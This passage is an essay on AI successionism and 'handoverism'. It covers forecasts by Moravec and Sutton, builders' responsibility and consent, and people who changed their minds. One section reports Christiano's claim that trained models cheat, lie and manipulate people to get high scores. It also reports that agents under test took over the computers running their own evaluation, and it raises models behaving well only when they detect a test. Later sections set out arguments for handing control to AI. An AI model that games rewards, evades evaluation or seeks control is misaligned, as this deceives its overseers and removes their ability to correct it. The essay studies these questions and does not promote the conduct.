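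Moravec's first generation of robots is at least 15 years behind schedule. He expected that by 2010 a machine would be able to clean a bathroom or repair a car, but the robot most people could buy that year was a vacuum cleaner. He did anticipate the robot vacuum. In 1999 he described a small one that would fit under furniture and return to a dock to recharge, three years before the first Roomba went on sale. When the company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, it said that a human operator would sometimes guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

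Reliability took longer to achieve than he expected. In 1995 a vehicle from his institute crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time. The public could not hail a driverless taxi until 25 years later, in 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

Mobile robots did become common in industry, though not quite as Moravec expected. In 1999 he counted only 10,000 at work worldwide. In 2025 Amazon announced that it alone had a million robots. Many of them navigate by codes stuck to the warehouse floor, although Moravec had thought the need for markers was one of the things keeping the market small.

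### Why counting operations misleads

Moravec assumed in his forecast that greater computing power would eventually lead to human abilities. In 1999 he said that if he was wrong, researchers would someday find skills that robots still lacked even with enough power to match the whole brain. By his figures, matching a mouse's brain takes 100 billion instructions a second. Phones now do more than that, but no robot can look after itself in an unfamiliar building as well as a mouse can.

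This might mean that brains have some ability that computers lack, but it could also mean only that the right programs are hard to find. De Garis admitted, when discussing his own estimates, that speed does not guarantee intelligence. An untrained language model performs as many operations for each word as a trained one, but it produces gibberish.

In 1991 Moravec wrote that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a human at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The computer ran at the same speed in every case, so no one could have judged from its speed how it compared with a person.

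Scaling by weight is also doubtful, because a gram of brain may do much more or much less computing than a gram of retina. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith compared several methods of estimation for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and thought that a thousand trillion operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain. This is only ten times Moravec's later figure. But he added that the machine would need the right software, which might be very hard to create.

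Moravec also got the order of progress wrong. He predicted that robots would move like lizards, then learn like mice, then imagine like monkeys, and reason like people only in the 2030s. Instead, AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics while robots still struggled with laundry. His mistake is surprising because he had helped explain why reasoning might come first. He argued that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving because animals' senses and movements have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps 100,000. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

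He put reasoning last anyway, because the reasoning programs of his day could use only small amounts of clear information prepared by people. He thought they would have to wait until robots could supply an organised description of the world. Developers of language models instead used the enormous amount of text that people had already written.

### What machines could do in 2026

The machines of 2026 were far more capable than anything Moravec or de Garis had. One common measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put it at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. But failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable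 because it has too few tasks that long.

The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When it released the third version of its test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on another with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. A score can therefore depend heavily on the software around a model.

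AI's share in AI research is harder to measure. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. In an independent test that July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

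Forecasts still varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked its panel about a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute said that its median expert was probably underestimating progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of about 60 per cent that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

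Moravec's date of 2040 now falls between the two medians. Everyone who has welcomed succession in the last few years has seen much more capable machines than he had, but not all of them have expected it to come sooner than he did.

### Sutton's bet against language models

The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton considers language models, the most impressive of these machines, a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent being tries things and learns from what happens. A language model learns what people have written, and he told Patel that this gives it no goal in the world and no way to find out, in ordinary use, whether what it said was right. After training, its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed. Sutton believes the world is far too large to learn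 in advance, so a mind that stops learning will always face some situations it can't handle.

Patel pointed out that developers do give language models goals, for example by rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics, and that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical rules but has to observe the consequences of an action in the real world.

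Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for a machine that learns from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevented it, but objected that in practice researchers who build human knowledge into their systems become attached to it and lose to others who rely on learning and more computing power. This happened in chess, Go and computer vision, but these examples all come from the history of one field, and Sutton said the pattern need not hold for the next 70 years.

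The scores on the ARC test also count against him to some extent, because a model that could only repeat what people wrote should do badly in environments nobody had described to it. He could fairly answer that such a model is only taking notes. Its weights don't change while it plays, so solving one puzzle doesn't make it better at the next unless someone trains it again.

Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent notices features of its world and sets itself small problems about them, as a baby does when it tries to get a toy to make a noise again. Solving a problem gives the agent an "option", a reusable way of acting. The agent learns what each option tends to lead to and combines these predictions into a model of the world for planning. OaK has much in common with Moravec's third generation of robots, which would also learn a model of the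 world and use it to rehearse.

Nobody has built such a mind on a large scale. Sutton told an MIT audience in May 2026 that he couldn't show them large examples because the design needs reliable continual learning, which "we don't have yet". When an ordinary network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before. He proposes to let each weight change at its own speed, so that most of the old knowledge remains, and to keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network can keep learning.

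Oak Lab is his attempt to do so. On 13 July 2026 Sutton announced on X that he and his former student Khurram Javed had left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's start-up. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* quotes him as writing that they had "broken away to start our own startup". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes another line, that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas". Sutton also spoke as a co-founder of Oak Lab in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

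The lab is small, and Javed said in the interview that it would grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three" people. The 20-watt mind is supposed to have a trillion parameters. Javed admitted this was impossible with current technology, since storing that many numbers in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton reasoned that if computers' efficiency doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. To reach 20 watts in ten years, Oak Lab would therefore need a design that could run on 2,000 watts today. To reach it in five years, when the gain would be only tenfold, the design would have to run on 200 watts.

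Funding is another indication of what Sutton can do. Keen raised $20 million in its first round, according to Amii, the Alberta institute that Sutton advises. Yann LeCun, who shares Sutton's doubts about language models, has raised more than a billion dollars for his own laboratory.

Sutton was once closer to the centre of the industry. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models* reports that he joined Keen in September 2023, after Google's DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory he had helped to lead. The move took him from one of the largest AI developers to one of the smallest. He made his best-known statement on succession, that people should not resist it, two months before he joined Keen.

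He does not seem to expect the successors soon. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create, and longer if they were to design and copy things without being asked. In the Sequoia interview a year later, he called his own plan "within reach". He was telling investors about a company he had just founded, so he had a reason to sound confident.

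In most respects, Sutton's position resembles Moravec's in the 1990s. He has a small laboratory and a design nobody has made work at scale, and he expects a long wait. But he has had far more influence than Moravec on today's machines. Developers use reinforcement learning, the field he helped to found, to train the language models he thinks are a dead end. If he is wrong about them and they take over, he will have contributed more to the takeover than Moravec did, because other people used the ideas he published.

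### Owners and unnamed staff

The contrast between early speculators and present builders fits Page better than Sutton. When he argued with Musk in July 2015, Page was chief executive of Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. He could decide how much Google spent on AI, a power Moravec and de Garis never came close to having. But the machines were still weak. DeepMind's best-known program had learned to play old Atari video games, and no computer had yet beaten a professional at Go on a full-size board without a handicap. Page stepped down as chief executive of Google's parent company in 2019, though he and his co-founder Sergey Brin kept a majority of the shareholder votes.

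Musk controls a company that trains frontier models, and he expects superhuman machines very soon. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, as he had said in 2024 about 2025. He therefore fits the picture of the present builder on all three counts, but his approval is the hardest to establish. He may have meant "biological bootloader" hopefully, which would make him a successionist with the means to act on that hope, or with resignation, like the employee who told Teslo that nobody could stop superintelligence, although Musk could at least stop his own company.

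Altman also fits, but in 2017 he welcomed a merger of humans and machines. Verdon's company designs an experimental computer chip and does not train frontier models, and Faggella does not build AI at all. Machines are much stronger now than when Moravec wrote, but neither Verdon nor Faggella has the influence over them that the word "builders" suggests.

That leaves the researcher at a major AI company who told Samuel he was fine with humans not surviving. Working there may put him closer to the machines than anyone else who has said such a thing, but Samuel doesn't name him or describe his job. He could be choosing what a frontier model learns, or he could be one of several thousand employees, working on something that hardly affects it. Without a name, readers can't look up what he believed before he joined or ask him when he expects the machines to arrive.

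## Whether closeness changes what an endorsement means

If a novelist, a roboticist in 1988 and the head of a frontier AI developer in 2026 each wrote that humanity should make way for its machines, readers might enjoy the novel and argue with the roboticist, but many would want someone to stop the company. No head of a frontier developer has said this so directly, though Musk's October remark about humanity as a biological bootloader may come close.

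All three make the same claim, so they are all right or all wrong, which is a problem for anyone who thinks closeness matters. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who makes it or when. Moravec's comparison between machines and children is therefore as strong or weak now as it was when no robot could clean a bathroom, even if the person making it owns a data centre.

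But the novelist needs to claim only that the outcome would be good, while the head of the company, if they mean to act on that claim, must also be entitled to bring the outcome about. In a passage from *Mind Children* that lukeprog reproduces, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and asked why anyone should rush towards them. He answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable", since disasters were bound to come sooner or later. By "we" he meant humanity. If the head of a developer used the same words, "we" would include the company's board, which could choose otherwise.

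### From an opinion to an act

A passenger who thinks it would be no great loss if the plane crashed is merely odd, but a pilot who thinks so should not be flying. The pilot's opinion is more alarming, though no more mistaken, because it suggests what the pilot might do when an engine fails.

An endorsement from someone who runs a frontier developer is alarming for the same reason. The pauses of 2026 showed that a company can stop for a while, and fear of losing control of AI gives its leader a reason to do so when the evidence of danger grows. A leader who would be content to lose control lacks that reason, and might even take the evidence as a sign of progress.

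People who build dangerous things often say somebody else would build them anyway. Moravec said something similar when he compared himself to a mosquito pushing at a boulder. In November 2026, two bloggers who both fear superintelligence argued about how good an excuse this is. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, criticised a strategy he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think safety-minded companies should stop building superintelligence, and worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do.

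Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts one will happen. Without a pause, he thinks, humanity's chances depend partly on having companies that take safety seriously, and SURA would damage those chances. Mowshowitz replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and need "a damn good reason" to carry on.

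If Alexander is right, an employee whose presence makes the machines safer may have such a reason. But an employee who would welcome succession can't claim that reason, because he hopes for the outcome he would be there to prevent. He also can't take much comfort in the thought that others would do the work anyway. He contributes to cosmic evolution only if his work makes a difference, and in that case he is partly to blame if the outcome is terrible.

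People can be responsible for an outcome they don't endorse. Two engineers who write the same code have the same effect on the world, even if one hopes AI will succeed humanity and the other fears it. But the law treats a driver who runs somebody over more harshly if he wanted them dead, and most people would judge the two engineers differently too.

### People who were never asked

Teslo finds it hard to see how plans for AI rule account for the consent of most of humanity. Moravec had little to say about consent in 1995, but people then had nothing definite to consent to, and nobody marched against his book *Mind Children*. Now that companies are trying to build superintelligence, the people it would affect are alive and can be asked, and some have already objected. Common Dreams reports that protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction in November 2026. Two months earlier, Senator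 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States.

In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a book about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, explains why developers build a technology they fear. He says humans have always accepted technological risk, and would "still be living in caves" if they hadn't. Requiring inventors to get everyone's consent is a lot to ask. Nobody held a referendum on the steam engine, and one person could have blocked vaccination if every invention had needed unanimous agreement.

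This is a good reply to anyone who demands unanimous consent. But most people who lived with steam engines eventually gained from them, and governments could regulate boilers after some had exploded. If machines took control of the future, nobody could regulate them afterwards.

A surgeon may presume an unconscious patient's consent to an operation because the patient would almost certainly want to live. A developer who hopes to cure diseases can similarly presume the consent of people who have never heard of the company, though the developer may be wrong about the risks. The laboratory researcher who told Samuel it was fine if humans did not survive can't presume consent, because nearly everyone would refuse. As Vox puts it, most people are "definitely not okay with it". So the lack of consent counts more heavily against a builder who accepts human extinction than against one who is trying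 to benefit people.

The researcher was speaking "on the cosmic level", where the refusal of eight billion people may seem unimportant. Samuel answers that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because things are only valuable *to* someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. An endorser could reply that things might also be valuable to future machines. But even if a universe of blissful machines would be better than one with people in it, that wouldn't give the employees of one company permission to replace people with machines.

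### Who stands to gain

The head of a frontier AI developer may also make a fortune from AI. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of a "handoff" to AI in a 2025 interview. In *AI*, a newsletter essay on who wants to give AI control, Parekh (2026) guesses that Brown was worth more than $20 billion after Anthropic's share sale. Brown was predicting a handoff, which is not the same as welcoming it. Still, someone with that much money at stake might find it easier than most people to believe the handoff will go well.

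A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but not to reject it. Moravec and de Garis published their arguments, so anyone can examine them without trusting either man. People have to trust the speaker when an argument depends on something only the speaker has seen. If a company claimed that its unreleased model was wiser than any human and deserved to be in charge, outsiders would have to trust the company about the model's wisdom, and the fact that the company sold the model would matter a great deal.

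Readers may also trust AI builders' judgment too much. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes the "prevailing assumption" that the people making AI must know best. The article is about insiders who warn of extinction, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but its criticism applies equally to insiders who would welcome extinction. An engineer may know better than a novelist when machines will outperform people, but that knowledge doesn't help much in deciding whether people should then let machines replace them.

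Endorsing human obsolescence may not be profitable. Customers, voters and regulators would mostly hate the idea, so a company usually has more to gain by promising that AI will empower everyone. If money distorts what its leaders say in public, they are more likely to hide an endorsement than to invent one. An insider who says openly that humans should make way is therefore probably sincere, though they could still be wrong. People can also have a stake in a belief without making any money from it, as Kulveit's theory of comfort suggests.

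### Does the human spirit live on?

In *Robot*, Moravec said intelligent machines would share human aims and values. Nobody could check this at the time because no machine had learned them. Researchers can now examine systems that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The laboratory researcher at Samuel's table drew comfort from their having learned this way when he said the human spirit would live on.

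If he meant only that human writing had shaped the machines, he was right, but nothing a machine did could prove him wrong. A model that used fluent English to defraud pensioners would still carry on the human spirit in this sense. If he meant that the machines would care about what people care about, he was making a prediction that researchers can test.

How developers train these models gives some reason to doubt the prediction. They first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. To do this well, the model must continue a nurse's notes and a blackmailer's letter equally convincingly, so the text alone doesn't determine whether it will resemble the nurse or the blackmailer. Developers then give the model tasks and reward the answers that score well. This later training strongly affects what the model tries to do, and its scoring rules come from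 a company rather than from human literature as a whole.

Paul Christiano helped invent a common form of this later training, in which human ratings determine the reward. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead. He points to the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

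Cheating in an exam is as human as anything in Shakespeare, as an endorser might point out. But the survival of the human spirit is much less of a consolation if it includes cheating. The researcher was presumably cheerful because he was thinking of the better parts of that spirit.

The evidence so far can't settle whether machines will inherit human values. Developers may learn to train models that are reliably honest, and the faults of today's systems may not appear in more capable ones. Good behaviour today would be no guarantee either, since a much cleverer model might behave well only because it detected that it was being tested. Still, the evidence makes the promise that machines will inherit our values harder to take on faith. Moravec could only guess in 1988, but someone who repeats the promise in 2026 while working for a company that has the test results ought to have looked at them.

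An argument's soundness still doesn't depend on its date. Moravec's premise was always either true or false, and people are now better placed to find out which. The novelist can read the published results too, so how close the machines are matters here, rather than how close the speaker is to them.

### People who changed their minds

If closeness matters as much as these arguments suggest, one might expect some endorsers to have had second thoughts as the machines improved. I. J. Good, Bill Joy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton all became more alarmed about AI, but most of them had never welcomed human obsolescence.

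Good began a 1965 paper with the sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good believed only better thinking could solve humanity's many problems, such as war and the nuclear arms race. Good also thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the paper usually leave out both the opening sentence and this condition.

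By 1970 Good doubted that an off switch would provide enough control. He pointed out that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. In a 1998 autobiographical note, written in the third person and quoted in the New Statesman (2023), he said that he "thinks we are lemmings". He now suspected that the word "survival" in his 1965 sentence "should be replaced by 'extinction'", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

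In 1959 Good predicted a kind of human obsolescence, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. But he wanted the machines to serve human beings, so he had never endorsed succession. It isn't obvious that he changed his mind because the machines were getting closer. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. By 1998, with two years left, there was no sign of one, which means he grew more afraid while his forecast was failing.

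Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had never endorsed obsolescence either. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Ray Kurzweil at a conference. He came to expect computers with the power of a human brain in about 30 years. In a passage that an online summary of the same title reproduces, he realised that he might be making tools for building "the technology that may replace our species". He asked himself how he felt about this and answered, "Very uncomfortable." The machines he feared were decades away and far from his own line of work, but he had begun to see that work as part of the cause. That was enough to make him urge scientists to give up some kinds of research.

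Yudkowsky is the only one of the four who had clearly endorsed succession. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager, he argued that people's only responsibility was to create something smarter than themselves, and that any later problems were not theirs to solve. He was willing to accept a superintelligence's judgment of what was right.

In 2000 he co-founded an institute to build such a machine himself. The next year he published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to design a benevolent one, and he gradually realised that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still want something terrible. AI had hardly become more capable in the meantime, so he changed his mind because of an argument, though responsibility may have made him examine it more carefully. In 2008 he looked back with horror that his earlier plans could have destroyed the world.

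Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, changed his mind because the machines seemed closer. He left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did. That month he also called it conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He meant this as a warning, whereas Moravec had welcomed the prospect.

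Hinton doesn't seem to have welcomed human obsolescence before 2023. In 2015 Bostrom asked him why he carried on with research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", an allusion to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the hydrogen bomb. He had done the work despite his worries, which is a different failing from thinking that machines should replace humans.

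The most famous changes of mind give little support to the idea that people who welcomed human obsolescence recant as the machines get closer. Hinton changed his mind because the machines were close, but he had not welcomed obsolescence before. Yudkowsky did recant, but while the machines were still far away. Moravec and Sutton have kept their views through the progress of the 2020s, and Musk has drifted toward endorsement.

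### Handoverism

In November 2026 a new word, "handoverism", spread through Silicon Valley for the view that humanity will or should let AI direct its future. Alexander had defined it in October, and Teslo brought it to wider attention in an essay on 11 November. Parekh reports that five days later the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told his followers that everyone thinking about AI should become familiar with it.

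In Teslo's account, handoverists want humanity to survive, comfortably looked after by machines whose decisions it no longer controls. She distinguishes them from people who welcome extinction, such as the essayist Ginevra Davis, who wrote that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Parekh cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the laboratories. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay, so her estimate is an impression, and "some version" can include a wide range of views.

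Alexander makes the case for handing over control to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He thinks of the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If robots turn out to be better than humans at collecting rubbish, people will let them do it, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He asks the reader to imagine an election between four human politicians and an AI that can't lie, wants only to serve the public and agrees with the reader more than any of the humans do.

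Alexander's most practical argument is about coups. Today, would-be tyrants need soldiers to obey them and workers to keep the economy going, and both can refuse. If AI replaced them, a president who commanded a robot army might not need anyone's cooperation. Dividing the command among several officials wouldn't help much, because they could plot together. He therefore suggests AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person. He admits that this would already be a form of handover, since government would ultimately rest on what the machines valued.

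This is a serious reason to give AI some power, and it doesn't depend on machines being better than people or more deserving of the future. In one of Alexander's other proposals, everyone would have an AI representative that voted on their behalf, and they could overrule it whenever they liked. But according to Teslo, he seems to favour a stronger version, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts that anyone could be sure enough of its benevolence. People can also change their rubbish collector or vote out a president, but they might not be able to dismiss a god, so they would be consenting once, on behalf of everyone born afterwards.

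Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, which he defines as the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or trample on their interests. But in a broader sense, someone who welcomes a handover for the sake of humans is also a successionist, since control can pass to AI systems without harming anyone. Alexander's distinction is still useful because he would oppose a takeover once it stopped being good for people, whereas Page or Sutton might not.

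Gurley's definition also combines a recommendation with a forecast. He wrote that many people in AI believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand over control. The research organisation Forethought allows that someone could accept the forecast but not the recommendation. Concerned that AIs could lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, it argues in an essay for AIs that reflect carefully on what is right and act on their conclusions. It adds that someone could think any handoff would be bad and still prefer, if there must be one, that control go to such AIs.

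The employee who told Teslo that AI rule was not his preferred outcome was resigned to it. Musk may have become resigned more slowly. Parekh reports that in 2015 Musk feared humans would end up as an AI's pet Labrador, and that by 2026 he had come to accept it.

Resignation is easier to understand in a novelist than in someone who builds the machines. A novelist who says nobody can stop superintelligence is describing what other people will do, while Musk, saying the same thing, is partly describing his own plans. An employee has much less power than Musk but could at least stop helping. So a resigned builder still faces the question of responsibility, although his resignation does show that he isn't working toward an outcome he wants.

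Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected both attitudes in his post of 22 November 2026 against a "handover" of society to AI. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wanted technology that gave all humans more agency. He also criticised as "lazy" the thinking of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to develop it safely. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

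Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Wang did mention that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to develop AI that improves itself. These steps are real but modest. Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, and if superintelligence isn't inevitable, he is one of the few people who can decide not to build it.
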